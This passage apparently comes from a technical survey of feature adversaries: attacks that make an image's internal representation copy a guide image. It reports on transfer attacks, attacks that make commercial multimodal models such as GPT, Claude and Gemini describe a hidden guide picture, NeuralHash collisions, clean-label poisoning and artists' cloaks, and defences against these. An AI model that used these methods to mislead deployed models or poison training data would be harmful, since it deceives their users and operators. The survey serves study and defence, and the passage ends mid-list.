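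They also suggested aiming at the centre of a class instead of at one photograph. A follow-up, *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, does something similar. It models the probability that a layer's outputs come from a given class and uses that probability as the attack's objective, so the attack no longer copies a particular image.

### Enlarging an existing change

Huang, Katsman and colleagues introduced the Intermediate Level Attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack*. The attack starts with an image made by another attack and uses no guide. It records how that image moved the outputs of one layer, then looks for a new image that moves them further in roughly the same direction. The change in a middle layer can grow a great deal while the pixels stay within the same limit, whereas a larger change in pixels is more visible.

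Let d′ be the change that the first attack caused in the chosen layer's outputs, and d″ the change that the new image causes. The second attack maximises the dot product d″·d′. For example, if the layer has two outputs and the first attack changed them by (4, 3), the second attack maximises 4a + 3b, where (a, b) is the change that the new image causes.

| New movement d″ | Length | Product with (4, 3) | Cosine of the angle to (4, 3) |
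|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| (8, 6) | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| (12, 2) | 12.2 | 54 | 0.89 |
| (−9, 12) | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The attack prefers (12, 2) to an exact doubling of the original movement, because it accepts a small change of direction in return for more length. The longest movement scores nothing because it is perpendicular to the original. A second version of the attack scores length and direction separately:

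```
maximise     α · (length of d″ / length of d′) + cosine of the angle between d″ and d′
```

In the example, this version prefers (12, 2) only if α is above about 0.26. This version lowered the attacked networks' accuracy by about one percentage point more than the simple product did, but the best α varied between target networks, so finding it requires access to the target.

For a fair comparison, Huang and colleagues ran the original attack for 20 steps, and their Intermediate Level Attack for 10 steps after 10 steps of the original. On CIFAR-10, with images made on ResNet18, a momentum label attack reduced the accuracy of three other networks to 34%, 35% and 45%. The Intermediate Level Attack reduced it further, to 31%, 30% and 38%. The improvement was much larger when the method started from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for changes barely large enough to fool the source network.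 Accuracies then fell from between 84% and 91% to between 42% and 57%. The method therefore helps most when the first attack leaves a lot of room to enlarge its change.

One test of the Intermediate Level Attack used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a pixel limit of 0.06, or about 15 of 256 levels. The attack started from images made on Inception-v3 with TAP, which pushes the outputs of all layers away from the source image's, and then modified them using an early convolutional layer. Inception-v4, a related network, classified 36% of the images correctly after TAP alone and 15% after the Intermediate Level Attack. For Inception-ResNet-v2, also related, the figures were 41% and 20%.

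The attacker can choose the layer without testing any other network. They run the attack once for each layer and, for each run, measure the ratio of the new movement to the old one at every depth. They pick the latest layer whose run still produces a peak in this ratio. In ResNet18, whose layers are numbered 0 to 6, that is layer 4. With the momentum attack as the starting point, this rule gave the best layer for three of the four CIFAR-10 source networks. For the fourth, GoogLeNet, it gave layer 9, but layer 3 would have been about one point better.

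Huang and colleagues propose that middle layers work best because of two opposing effects. In later layers, the direction of an ordinary label attack was closer to that of a change that fools all four of their test networks at once, so later layers give a direction that transfers better. The last layers, however, are too closely tied to the source network's class boundaries. When the researchers started from the change that fools all four networks, the attack improved most in the early layers, which fits this explanation. This test isn't a realistic attack, though, because that change was computed on the same networks it was meant to transfer to.

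### Pushing every layer away from the source

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, in *FDA*, also from 2019, start from an observation about label attacks. They reconstructed pictures from the late layers of images that a label attack had altered, and the pictures still closely resembled the original. Their Feature Disruptive Attack tries to remove that information:

1. At each position in a layer, average the outputs of all the filters for the unaltered image.
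2. Treat the filters above the average as support for the current label, and the others as opposition to it.
3. Change the image so that the opposing outputs grow and the supporting ones shrink.
4. Do this at every nonlinear layer at once, within the pixel limit.

For one layer, the quantity to increase is

```
log(length of the list of opposing outputs) − log(length of the list of supporting outputs)
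```

Suppose four filters give 5, 3, 1 and 1 at some position. The average is 2.5, so the first two are support and the others opposition. The score is log √2 − log √34, or about −1.4. If the attack changes the outputs to 1, 1, 5 and 3, the score with the same grouping becomes +1.4. The attack has reversed which filters are strong without using a guide image to set the new pattern. It also uses every layer, so the attacker doesn't have to find the best one.

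On ImageNet networks that the attacker could read, the Feature Disruptive Attack changed the label of 98% to nearly 100% of images at a limit of 4 levels. A standard label attack did about as well, and slightly better on two of the five networks, but the Feature Disruptive Attack produced labels that the network had originally ranked much lower. On ResNet-152, its new labels had ranked 413th on average before the attack, compared with 21st for the standard attack.

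Ganeshan and colleagues tested their attack on Show-and-Tell, a photo-captioning system the attacker couldn't read. It contains a copy of Inception-v3 that its developers had trained for two million more steps, so it is closely related to the source network. They made the attack images on the original Inception-v3, with a limit of 8 levels on pixel changes. The CIDEr score, which measures how well the captions match ones written by people, was 103 for unaltered images. Three label attacks reduced it to between 47 and 49, while the Feature Disruptive Attack reduced it to 4.9, close to the 2.8 the system scores on pure noise.

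This is strong evidence that disrupting the inner layers transfers well to a system built on the same network. It provides little evidence about transfer to unrelated networks, whose filters won't correspond one to one with the source's.

### The same attacks under equal conditions

Each method outperformed the attacks its inventors chose to compare it with, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed such comparisons in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* and judged only about half of them fair. Some papers, for example, computed the new attack's gradients on several transformed copies of an image at each step but allowed the older attack only one copy. With equal numbers of copies, the oldest attack of that type outperformed all its successors. Zhao and colleagues also found that running some attacks for more steps can make the images transfer worse, because the images become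 too specific to the source network.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large comparison. It used ResNet-50 to make adversarial images from 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels and taking ten steps for most untargeted attacks. The table shows the average share of these images that the other networks misclassified. The first three attacks below the momentum baseline work on a middle layer, and the last two use the label.

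| Attack | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (momentum label attack) | 50% | 23% | 41% |
| Intermediate Level Attack | 56% | 25% | 40% |
| FIA (2021) | 59% | 25% | 41% |
| BFA | 90% | 74% | 45% |
| MEF | 94% | 82% | 48% |
| OPS | 99% | 95% | 61% |

The Intermediate Level Attack improves only slightly on the momentum attack, as it did in its own CIFAR-10 tests. It fooled VGG-16 with 69% of images, against 93% for TAP, although Huang and colleagues had reported that it clearly beat TAP on Inception networks. Later methods target outputs more selectively. FIA averages each output's importance for the label over randomly masked copies of the image, then suppresses the important outputs. BFA also tries to distinguish outputs that only the source network relies on from those that other networks share.

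Feature-level methods no longer transfer best. MEF uses an ordinary label loss but looks for regions where small shifts of the image barely weaken the attack. OPS averages label gradients over many transformed and slightly perturbed versions of the image. Both beat BFA on every group of networks in the table. Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between different types of attack, because an attacker can combine them and because the strongest methods often need many more gradient computations. The ranking therefore doesn't prove that the label is the better target, but it does show that good transfer doesn't require a middle-layer loss and that the older middle-layer losses are no longer enough to achieve it.

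One feature-level method, LTP, does come close. It trains a generator to produce changes that push a classifier's feature maps away from those of the original image. Its average over all the networks in the benchmark was 75%, compared with 78% for MEF and 91% for OPS.

### Transformers and adversarially trained networks

Older attacks transfer much less well from a convolutional network to a transformer than to another convolutional network. The Intermediate Level Attack fooled VGG-16 with 69% of its images but the basic vision transformer, ViT, with only 13%. Networks that borrow more from convolutional designs were easier to fool. BFA fooled Visformer, which mixes convolutions with attention, with 86% of its images and ViT with 53%.

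Low figures like these partly reflect the choice of source network. When Wang and colleagues ran a simple attack on four convolutional networks at once, the four transformers misclassified 54% of the images on average, up from 23% for images made on ResNet-50 alone.

On the adversarially trained network, nearly every untargeted attack scored between 38% and 50%, including attacks that did badly on the other networks. The measure counts every wrong label, and adversarially trained networks mislabel many ordinary photographs, so most of the 40% or so is probably mistakes the network would make without an attack. If so, BFA's 45% is a gain of only a few points.

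Targeted attacks make this clearer, because a network rarely gives a chosen wrong label by accident. In the benchmark, OPS made the adversarially trained network give the intended label for 45% of images. No other targeted attack did so for more than 0.3%.

Wang and colleagues' results for targeted attacks are mixed, although they conclude that manipulating intermediate layers consistently beats manipulating the final scores. CFM, which mixes the feature maps of other, unaltered photographs into those of the attacked image during the attack, got the intended label from the other convolutional networks for 55% of images, compared with 20% for an attack that simply raises the target's class score. But FFT, which strengthens the target class's features in a middle layer and weakens the original's, reached only 11%. BFA, the strongest of the three middle-layer attacks in the table above, fell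 to 4% when given a target. L2T, which learns how to transform the image before each gradient step, beat all of them with 83%.

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) tested older attacks on eight networks with strong defences, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids. The scores, which are probably the percentages of images that fooled each network, all lie between about 5 and 23. The attacks included two ways of training a generator: CDA, which uses the class scores, and BIA, which disrupts a middle layer. BIA did better on all eight targets when the source was any of three convolutional networks, but CDA did better on seven of them when the source was a vision transformer. So whether a middle-layer loss helps depends on the source network as well as the target.

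### Shared training data and visible changes

In most of these experiments, the source and target networks were trained on the same photographs with the same labels. Inkawhich and colleagues' argument for transfer depends on this, because they expect networks trained on similar data to learn similar features. A target trained on other data, or for another purpose, may share fewer features with the source, so success between two ImageNet classifiers is weak evidence that the attack would transfer to such a target.

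Experiments can also give the attacker information it would not have in practice. Inkawhich and colleagues report the Activation Attack's results at the layers that worked best on the target network, whereas Huang and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer uses only the source network.

Most of the results above also allow larger pixel changes, with limits of 15 to 18 levels, compared with the 10 that Sabour and colleagues chose to keep them invisible. Even at the same limit, Zhao and colleagues found by five measures that almost all transfer attacks were easier to see than a standard label attack. Some of the progress in transfer may therefore have made the changes more visible.

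The main gap for feature adversaries is that these studies count labels, which don't show how closely the unseen network's outputs for the altered image match its outputs for the guide. The network might give the altered image a third label even though its outputs have moved part of the way towards the guide's. A researcher could easily measure this by running the source, the guide and the altered image through that network and computing the distance ratio in each layer, but none of the transfer studies described here reports that ratio.

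## Tests on systems in use

Companies rarely let outsiders see the weights of their image systems, and they can change the systems without telling anyone. Tests on these systems show whether a copied representation survives both an unknown encoder and unknown image processing. The results are harder to interpret than those of laboratory tests because the tester usually gets only the system's final answer.

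Researchers have tested feature adversaries on commercial models that describe images and on the software behind a photo scanner that Apple planned. Others have used the technique to plant misleading pictures in training data, and artists have used it to protect their work from image generators.

### Commercial models that describe images

GPT, Claude and Gemini are multimodal large language models, which accept images as well as text. In most such models, the language model receives the output of an image encoder. An attacker can't inspect a commercial model's encoder but can download others, mainly from the CLIP family. The attacker makes a feature adversary using these open encoders, sends it to the commercial model and asks for a description. The attack succeeds if the model describes the guide image instead of the source.

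Early attempts mostly failed. One method from 2023 matched the guide's embedding in a single CLIP encoder. When Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried it on GPT-4o, it succeeded with 2% of images. Their own method, M-Attack, repeats these steps 300 times:

1. Cut out a random piece of the altered image, covering between half and all of it, and enlarge the piece to full size.
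2. Compute the cosine similarity between the piece's embedding and that of the guide (or a random piece of the guide) in three CLIP encoders, and average the three results.
3. Move each colour value a small step in the direction that raises the average, staying within the pixel limit.

Random cropping mattered most to the attack's success on the commercial models. Without it, the altered image ended up closer to the guide in the open encoders, but the attack worked worst on the commercial models, probably because the match relied on peculiarities of the open encoders. Cropping forces every large piece of the image to resemble the guide, which is harder to achieve through such peculiarities alone.

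Li and colleagues tested 100 photographs at three pixel limits:

| Pixel limit δ | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

At the limit of 16, M-Attack also succeeded with 95% of images on GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It succeeded with 37% of images on Claude 3.7.

### Matching parts of the picture

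M-Attack compares one embedding for the whole image, or for a large piece of it. FOA-Attack, which Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, also compares smaller parts. It takes the encoder's output for each patch, groups similar patches into three or five clusters, and matches the altered image's clusters to the guide's.

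The matching uses optimal transport, a method for pairing two sets at the lowest total cost. Suppose each image has two clusters, and the cost of a pair is 1 minus their cosine similarity:

```
                     guide cluster A    guide cluster B
altered cluster 1          0.2                0.9
altered cluster 2          0.3                0.6
```

If each altered cluster simply took its nearest partner, both would choose A, and the attack would ignore whatever B represents. Optimal transport has to use both guide clusters. The cheapest way is to pair 1 with A and 2 with B, at a cost of 0.8, since the other pairing costs 1.2. To reduce the cost further, the attacker has to make cluster 2 look more like B. (The actual method also spreads each match slightly over several partners, which makes it quicker to compute.)

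A cluster may have no good match, for example when the source has a large patch of sky and the guide shows an indoor scene. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) therefore give poorly matched clusters less weight in IAU-FOA, the method they present in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. IAU-FOA also optimises five copies of the image at once, with random colour shifts and brightness from a quarter to four times the original.

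In a test on six commercial models with 100 pairs of images, the full method succeeded 85.5% of the time. Removing the brightness and colour changes lowered this to 67.5%, and removing the matching of parts lowered it to 69.2%. Using ordinary optimal transport instead of the relaxed version lowered it by only about four percentage points.

The evidence for another ingredient, weighting the open encoders, is weaker. FOA-Attack gives less weight to an encoder whose match with the guide is improving quickly, so that the others can catch up, while IAU-FOA gives it more. IAU-FOA's rule scored 5.5 points better than equal weights, but random weights also scored 1.7 points better. With only 100 pairs per model, it is hard to say how much the rule itself matters.

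### Using more encoders and more layers

Another method, MPCAttack, copies the guide's representations in several encoders. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. It combines a CLIP encoder with encoders trained in other ways, including DINOv2, which learned from images without any text. It also pushes the altered image away from the source's representation and mixes in descriptions of the two pictures written by an open model.

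PRAF-Attack, the method of *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, matches intermediate layers as well as the last one. It starts with a coarse 56 × 56 version of the guide and moves to 112 × 112 and then 224 × 224 pixels, so that it settles the overall layout before the details. Matching the intermediate layers helps most, raising the average success rate on five models, three of them commercial, from 63% to 81%, and the rate on GPT-5.4 from 36% to 69%.

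Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, match the outputs of a block of late layers in each of three CLIP encoders. Their method, O-Attack, randomly switches off parts of the encoders so the altered image can't rely on any single part. It also pulls the image towards a written description of the guide and away from one of the source. With a pixel limit of 16, it succeeded with an average of 77% of images across ten leading models, from 62% on MiMo V2.5 to 86% on Grok 4.3. M-Attack averaged 36% on the same models.

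The tests of IAU-FOA give the fairest comparison of several methods, because all the attacks in the table below used the same five open encoders, 1,000 pairs of source and guide images, and pixel limit of 16. A dash means the researchers did not report that test.

| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 29.6% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 35.0% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
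| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 58.1% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 34.2% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 34.0% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Newer models aren't reliably harder to fool. In the PRAF-Attack paper's tests, MPCAttack succeeded with 88% of images on GPT-4o but only 38% on GPT-5.4 under the same conditions. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained its newer models to resist such images or whether the improvement came with a different encoder. Claude seems to have become easier to fool. The MPCAttack paper reported an 8% success rate on Claude 3.5, while later tests found between 62% and 77% on the Claude 4 models. These tests used different images and judges, but that probably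 doesn't explain such a large gap.

The attack needs little equipment. PRAF-Attack made an image in under two minutes on a data-centre chip, and O-Attack took about four minutes on a gaming graphics card. The attacker doesn't have to query the commercial model while making the image, so the model's operator can't spot the attack from a series of suspicious requests.

### Who decides that the attack worked

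Usually in these tests, the attacked model describes both the altered image and the guide, and a second language model, often GPT-4o, scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as a success if the score passes a threshold.

The results depend heavily on the threshold. In the PRAF-Attack study's instructions to its judge, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means that the two texts have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details, while a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that they share only a general theme. M-Attack's first tests counted any score above 0.3 as a success, which helps explain its 95% on GPT-4o. In the PRAF-Attack study, which used a threshold of 0.5 and ten times as many images, M-Attack reached 68% on the same model.

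Here is how PRAF-Attack's own success rate changes as the threshold rises:

| Threshold | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% | 41.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | 20.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% |

Attackers can often make a commercial model name the guide's main subject, but they usually fail to make the newer models give a description that closely matches the guide's. M-Attack's first tests showed a similar pattern with a different measure. Li and colleagues labelled each guide by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the images but all of them for only 13%. GPT-4o also did the matching here, although the researchers checked a fifth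 of its decisions by hand.

At a threshold of 0.5, the judge very rarely seems to count unrelated descriptions as successes. One older attack, Chain of Attack, scored an average of 0.1% on the six commercial models in the IAU-FOA tests.

The measure for untargeted attacks, which need only change the description, is less reliable. In MPCAttack's tests, Chain of Attack was counted as successful on 36% of images with Claude 3.5 but 5% with GPT-5, though it almost never made either model give the guide's description. Claude 3.5 may describe similar pictures in more varied ways, so MPCAttack's untargeted score of 67% on that model is weaker evidence of success than it appears.

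A test with known answers depends less on a judge's opinion. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about photographs from a standard collection with human-written answers. Average accuracy was 61% on the unaltered photographs and 16% after O-Attack. The drop shows that the altered images affect more than one kind of request, but the test counts any wrong answer, not only those that fit the guide.

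Scores also depend on which images are tested. In the IAU-FOA study, three attacks against the same six models each scored about ten points higher on a set of 100 image pairs than on the full 1,000. Because all three scores rose by a similar amount, the smaller set was probably easier. The researchers also chose some of their settings by testing on the commercial models with 100 pairs. A real attacker could do the same, but only by sending the company many altered images.

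Studies of the same attack on the same model can report different success rates. MPCAttack succeeded 62.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 in the PRAF-Attack study and 77.6% in the O-Attack study. The two teams selected their guide images separately and may have tested different versions of Gemini. A company can replace the model behind a name, or change how it shrinks images, without notice. A success rate on a commercial model therefore applies only to the time of the test, and other researchers may not be able to repeat it.

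### Filters, reasoning and visible changes

A simple defence is to process every image before it reaches the model, in the hope of destroying the small changes. Jia and colleagues tried six such filters in their IAU-FOA tests. The table gives average success on six commercial models with the easier set of 100 pairs.

| Filter | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 64.0% | 80.3% |
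| Fewer colour levels (4 bits per channel) | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Smoothing that keeps edges | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| Network that compresses and rebuilds the image (ComDefend) | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median of each 3 × 3 block of pixels | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| Network that removes adversarial changes (DISCO) | 38.2% | 58.7% |

The median filter, which takes one line of code, did about as well as the two trained networks. None of the filters stopped more than about a third of the successful IAU-FOA attacks. The attacks weren't designed to get past these filters, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. A filter must also leave ordinary pictures readable, which these success rates don't measure.

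DiffPure does better. It adds random noise to the image and then uses an image generator to remove the noise, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. On four open models, it cut PRAF-Attack's average success rate from 89% to 43% and M-Attack's from 61% to 14%. But running a generator on every image takes a lot of computation.

Letting the model reason for longer doesn't protect it much. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning happens in text, after the encoder has processed the picture. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, O-Attack's success rate went from 64% to 70%. Both percentages are whole numbers, so the test was probably small, perhaps 100 images, and a six-point difference could easily be chance. But neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.8 became consistently harder to fool as its reasoning effort increased.

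At a pixel limit of 16, a person who looks closely at a smooth area of the picture may see a faint texture. PRAF-Attack's images had an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 28 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of roughly 10 levels per colour value. O-Attack's average on six commercial models was 81% at a limit of 16 and 48% at a limit of 8.

PRAF-Attack tends to fail when the guide is mostly dense text, or when the source has strong patterns, such as black and white stripes. A page of text has no simple layout for the coarse early stages of the attack to copy, and strong patterns in the source are hard to cover with small changes.

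### Apple's image hashes

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compute a short code, called a hash, for each photograph, and the system would compare it with the hashes of known images. The phone would not send the photographs to anyone for comparison.

An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes. Apple used a perceptual hash, NeuralHash, which should stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. A convolutional network turns the picture into a list of 128 numbers, φ(I). The system then computes 96 different weighted sums of those numbers and keeps only their signs:

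```
bit i of the hash = 1 if w_i · φ(I) is at least 0, otherwise 0        (i = 1 to 96)
```

The 96 bits can form about 8 × 10²⁸ different hashes, so two unrelated photographs should almost never share one. For an attacker who has the network, however, deliberately producing a match is easier than copying a representation, because each sum only has to fall on the same side of zero as the guide's, not equal it. About half of the bits of two unrelated pictures agree by chance, so the attacker has to push roughly 48 sums across zero and keep the other 48 from crossing.

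The network was already on people's devices, and on 18 August 2021 a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published instructions for extracting it. Within hours, the researcher Cory Cornelius posted a grey, noisy picture with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Anish Athalye, another researcher, soon released a program that changes a picture of the user's choice until it has a chosen hash. The pictures this program makes are close to feature adversaries. Cornelius's picture was not one, because it didn't start from a natural picture that had to keep its appearance.

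Apple replied that the extracted network was a generic version, not the final one, and pointed to other safeguards. An account would need about 30 matches before Apple could look at anything, a second, secret hash would check the matches on Apple's servers, and people would review the pictures before Apple reported anyone. The second hash is the strongest technical safeguard, because an image that fools the public network would also have to fool one that the attacker can't inspect. Nobody outside Apple could test whether such an image would fool both.

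Struppek and others studied the extracted network more systematically in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. With small changes, they could give most of the pictures they tried the same hash as another image. Changing a picture's hash to any different value was even easier, and simple edits such as rotation were often enough. The second weakness is more serious for a scanner, because a person can avoid detection by changing the hash without knowing any hash in the database.

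Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. The collisions probably played only a small part. Most of the criticism came from privacy groups and security researchers who feared that governments would make Apple search for other kinds of images, and Apple later gave similar reasons for its decision.

### Planted training images

In the attacks described so far, the network's weights stay fixed. Shafahi and others (2018), in *Poison Frogs!*, used the same kind of objective to interfere with training instead. Their attacker wants a classifier to mislabel one particular photograph, t, which the attacker doesn't alter at all. To do this, the attacker makes a training image x from an ordinary photograph b that belongs to another class:

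```
minimise     ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²
```

Clean-label poisoning is the feature attack with a penalty on the size of the change instead of a pixel limit. Suppose the source photograph b shows a dog and the guide t shows a fish. The finished image still looks like a dog, so a person who checks the training data will correctly label it "dog", which is why researchers call the method "clean-label". But the image's representation is close to that of the fish. If someone then trains a new last layer to label this representation "dog", the layer will probably label the fish "dog" too.

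People with few images often keep an existing network and train only a new last layer. In a test of the attack on this kind of training, using the InceptionV3 network and photographs of dogs and fish, a single planted image made the classifier mislabel the chosen photograph in all 1,099 trials. Accuracy on other photographs hardly changed, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

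The attack was harder when the whole network was trained. The earlier layers learned to separate the planted image from the target, so the two images' representations no longer matched. Shafahi and others had to plant about 50 images and blend a faint copy of the target into each. These images are not quite feature adversaries, because they contain some of the target's visible content.

Schwarzschild and others (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, ran several poisoning attacks under the same conditions and found that many of the original successes depended on favourable settings. Attacks often failed when the victim used a different network, a larger training set or routine random changes to the training images. Some of the supposedly clean images were also visibly distorted.

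A different objective worked better on networks trained from scratch. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and others (2020) chose planted images that affect the weights during training much as mislabelling the target would. They used this method to poison a model trained with Google's commercial AutoML service. The best evidence that such poisoning works on a commercial system therefore comes from a method that doesn't copy filter outputs.

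### Artists' cloaks

Image generators can learn to imitate an artist from a small number of pictures. Glaze, a free program that Shan and others at the University of Chicago released in 2023, tries to prevent this by turning each published picture into a feature adversary. The source is the artist's picture. The guide is the same picture redrawn by software in a very different style, for example as an abstract painting. The program then solves this problem:

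```
minimise     ‖φ(x + r) − φ(guide)‖² + α · max(LPIPS distance − p, 0)
```

Here x is the picture, r is the change, and φ is the generator's image encoder. The second term is zero as long as the perceptual distance between the original and altered pictures stays below the limit p. The artist's followers see nearly the same picture, but a generator trained on it learns the wrong style.

Shan and others asked more than 1,000 artists to judge imitations made from pictures protected with Glaze. By the artists' judgments, Glaze disrupted the imitation more than 92% of the time in ordinary conditions, and more than 85% when the imitator tried some countermeasures.

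Nightshade, from the same group, aims to damage the generator. It alters a picture of one thing, such as a dog, so that its features match those of a generated picture of something else, such as a cat. The caption stays "dog". A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts drawing cats when asked for dogs. In the group's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could make the generator Stable Diffusion XL draw one subject wrongly. This small number can be enough because a generator's training data may contain relatively few pictures of any one subject.

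Artists have downloaded the two programs millions of times, which shows how much they want protection but not whether it works. Companies rarely publish what they train on or how they clean it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether cloaked pictures have ever changed a commercial generator.

In laboratory tests, Hönig and others (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tried Glaze and two similar programs against an imitator with modest skills and ordinary tools. One of the most effective methods was to add random noise to the protected picture and then enlarge it with a standard program. People who compared the results often found these imitations about as good as ones made from unprotected pictures.

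LightShed (2025), by Foerster and others, is more specialised. Its developers could make as many pairs of original and protected pictures as they liked by running Nightshade, and they trained a network on such pairs to recognise and subtract the changes. It detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could also remove changes made by other programs, including Glaze.

The makers of Glaze responded to the first study with an update meant to resist the enlarging method. They had already warned that Glaze wasn't a permanent solution and that later techniques might defeat it. They describe Nightshade's purpose as raising the cost of training on pictures without permission, so that paying artists for licences becomes more attractive. A removable cloak still serves that purpose if removing it from millions of pictures costs enough, though a network like LightShed's makes removal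 cheaper.

An update protects only the pictures that artists publish afterwards. Anyone who has copied an older picture can keep it until a better removal method appears, so the artist has to choose a change that will withstand tools that don't exist yet. An attacker who sends an altered image to a commercial model needs it to work only once.

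## Detectors that read filter outputs

People can't see the changes in a feature adversary, but a program that inspects the network's inner layers might detect them. The attack makes a layer's filter outputs copy those of another image, but the copied outputs may still differ measurably from those of ordinary photographs. If so, a detector could check each image's filter outputs and refuse to classify suspicious images. The operator wouldn't have to retrain the network or work out the altered image's true label.

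Researchers have found many such traces, mostly in images made by label attacks. But an attacker who knows what the detector measures can usually remove them.

### Statistics of single filters

Li and Li's first detector, which they later dropped, looked for extreme values in the directions where ordinary images vary least. They found these directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks perpendicular directions by how widely a set of points spreads along them. In VGG's first fully connected layer, 50,000 ordinary photographs and 4,000 label adversaries overlapped in the leading directions. Some adversaries were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean in the last 1,000 to 1,500 directions, but an attacker could remove these extreme values.

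They replaced it with statistics from the convolutional layers. Each filter's output is a grid of numbers, so a single image already provides a whole distribution for each filter. AlexNet's first layer, for instance, gives 3,025 numbers per filter. For each layer, the detector computes:

1. The smallest and largest output of each filter.
2. The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each filter's outputs.
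3. The normalised PCA coefficients. At each position in the grid, the outputs of all K filters form a list of K numbers. The detector subtracts the average list, projects the result onto each PCA direction, and divides by the standard deviation of ordinary images in that direction. It then averages the absolute values over all positions.

Suppose ordinary images have a standard deviation of 2 in some direction, and an image's projections at four positions are 1, −3, 4 and −2. Dividing by 2 and ignoring the signs gives 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 1. The coefficient is the average of these, 1.25. If the projections followed a bell curve, the coefficient for an ordinary image would average about 0.8.

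These statistics reduce AlexNet's first layer from 290,400 numbers to 576. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups with a flat boundary, then sorts images by these statistics. One SVM per layer forms a cascade:

1. The first SVM sees only the first layer's statistics. It clears the images that are plainly ordinary and passes the rest on.
2. The next SVM sees the statistics of the first two layers for the remaining images, and again clears some.
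3. The cascade flags an image as adversarial if no SVM has cleared it.

This order saves work because ordinary images are easier to recognise than adversarial ones. On VGG, the first layer alone cleared more than 80% of ordinary images without a mistake. The fractions of images passed on by each SVM multiply. If each of five SVMs passed on half the ordinary images it saw, the cascade would flag only 3% of them. But if each passed on 97% of the adversarial images, the rate Li and Li chose for AlexNet, the cascade would catch only 86% of them.

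| Network | Adversarial images | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Label attack (L-BFGS) | 83.4% | 90.7% |
| VGG-16 | Label attack (L-BFGS) | 90.7% | – |
| AlexNet | Evolved patterns | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50 | DeepFool | – | over 90% |

AUC is the chance that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The evolved patterns are abstract images that people can't recognise, and the detector caught them without training on any. The cascade also did better than any single layer. The best single layer reached 79% on AlexNet and 84% on VGG-16.

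The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because Li and Li tested the cascade on 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 L-BFGS adversaries. If every image counts equally, a detector that never flagged anything would be 71% accurate.

Li and Li cite the feature adversary but don't test their cascade on it. Their results are weak evidence of how the cascade would do, since it reads convolutional layers and an attacker who copies the guide's outputs in FC7 doesn't match the guide's outputs in those layers. An attacker can also compute the gradient of a percentile like that of any other output, because a percentile is the output at whichever position has that rank. This weakens Li and Li's reason for expecting their statistics to block gradient-based attacks, which was that extremes and percentiles aren't smooth functions.

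### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including two ideas from Li and Li. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier.
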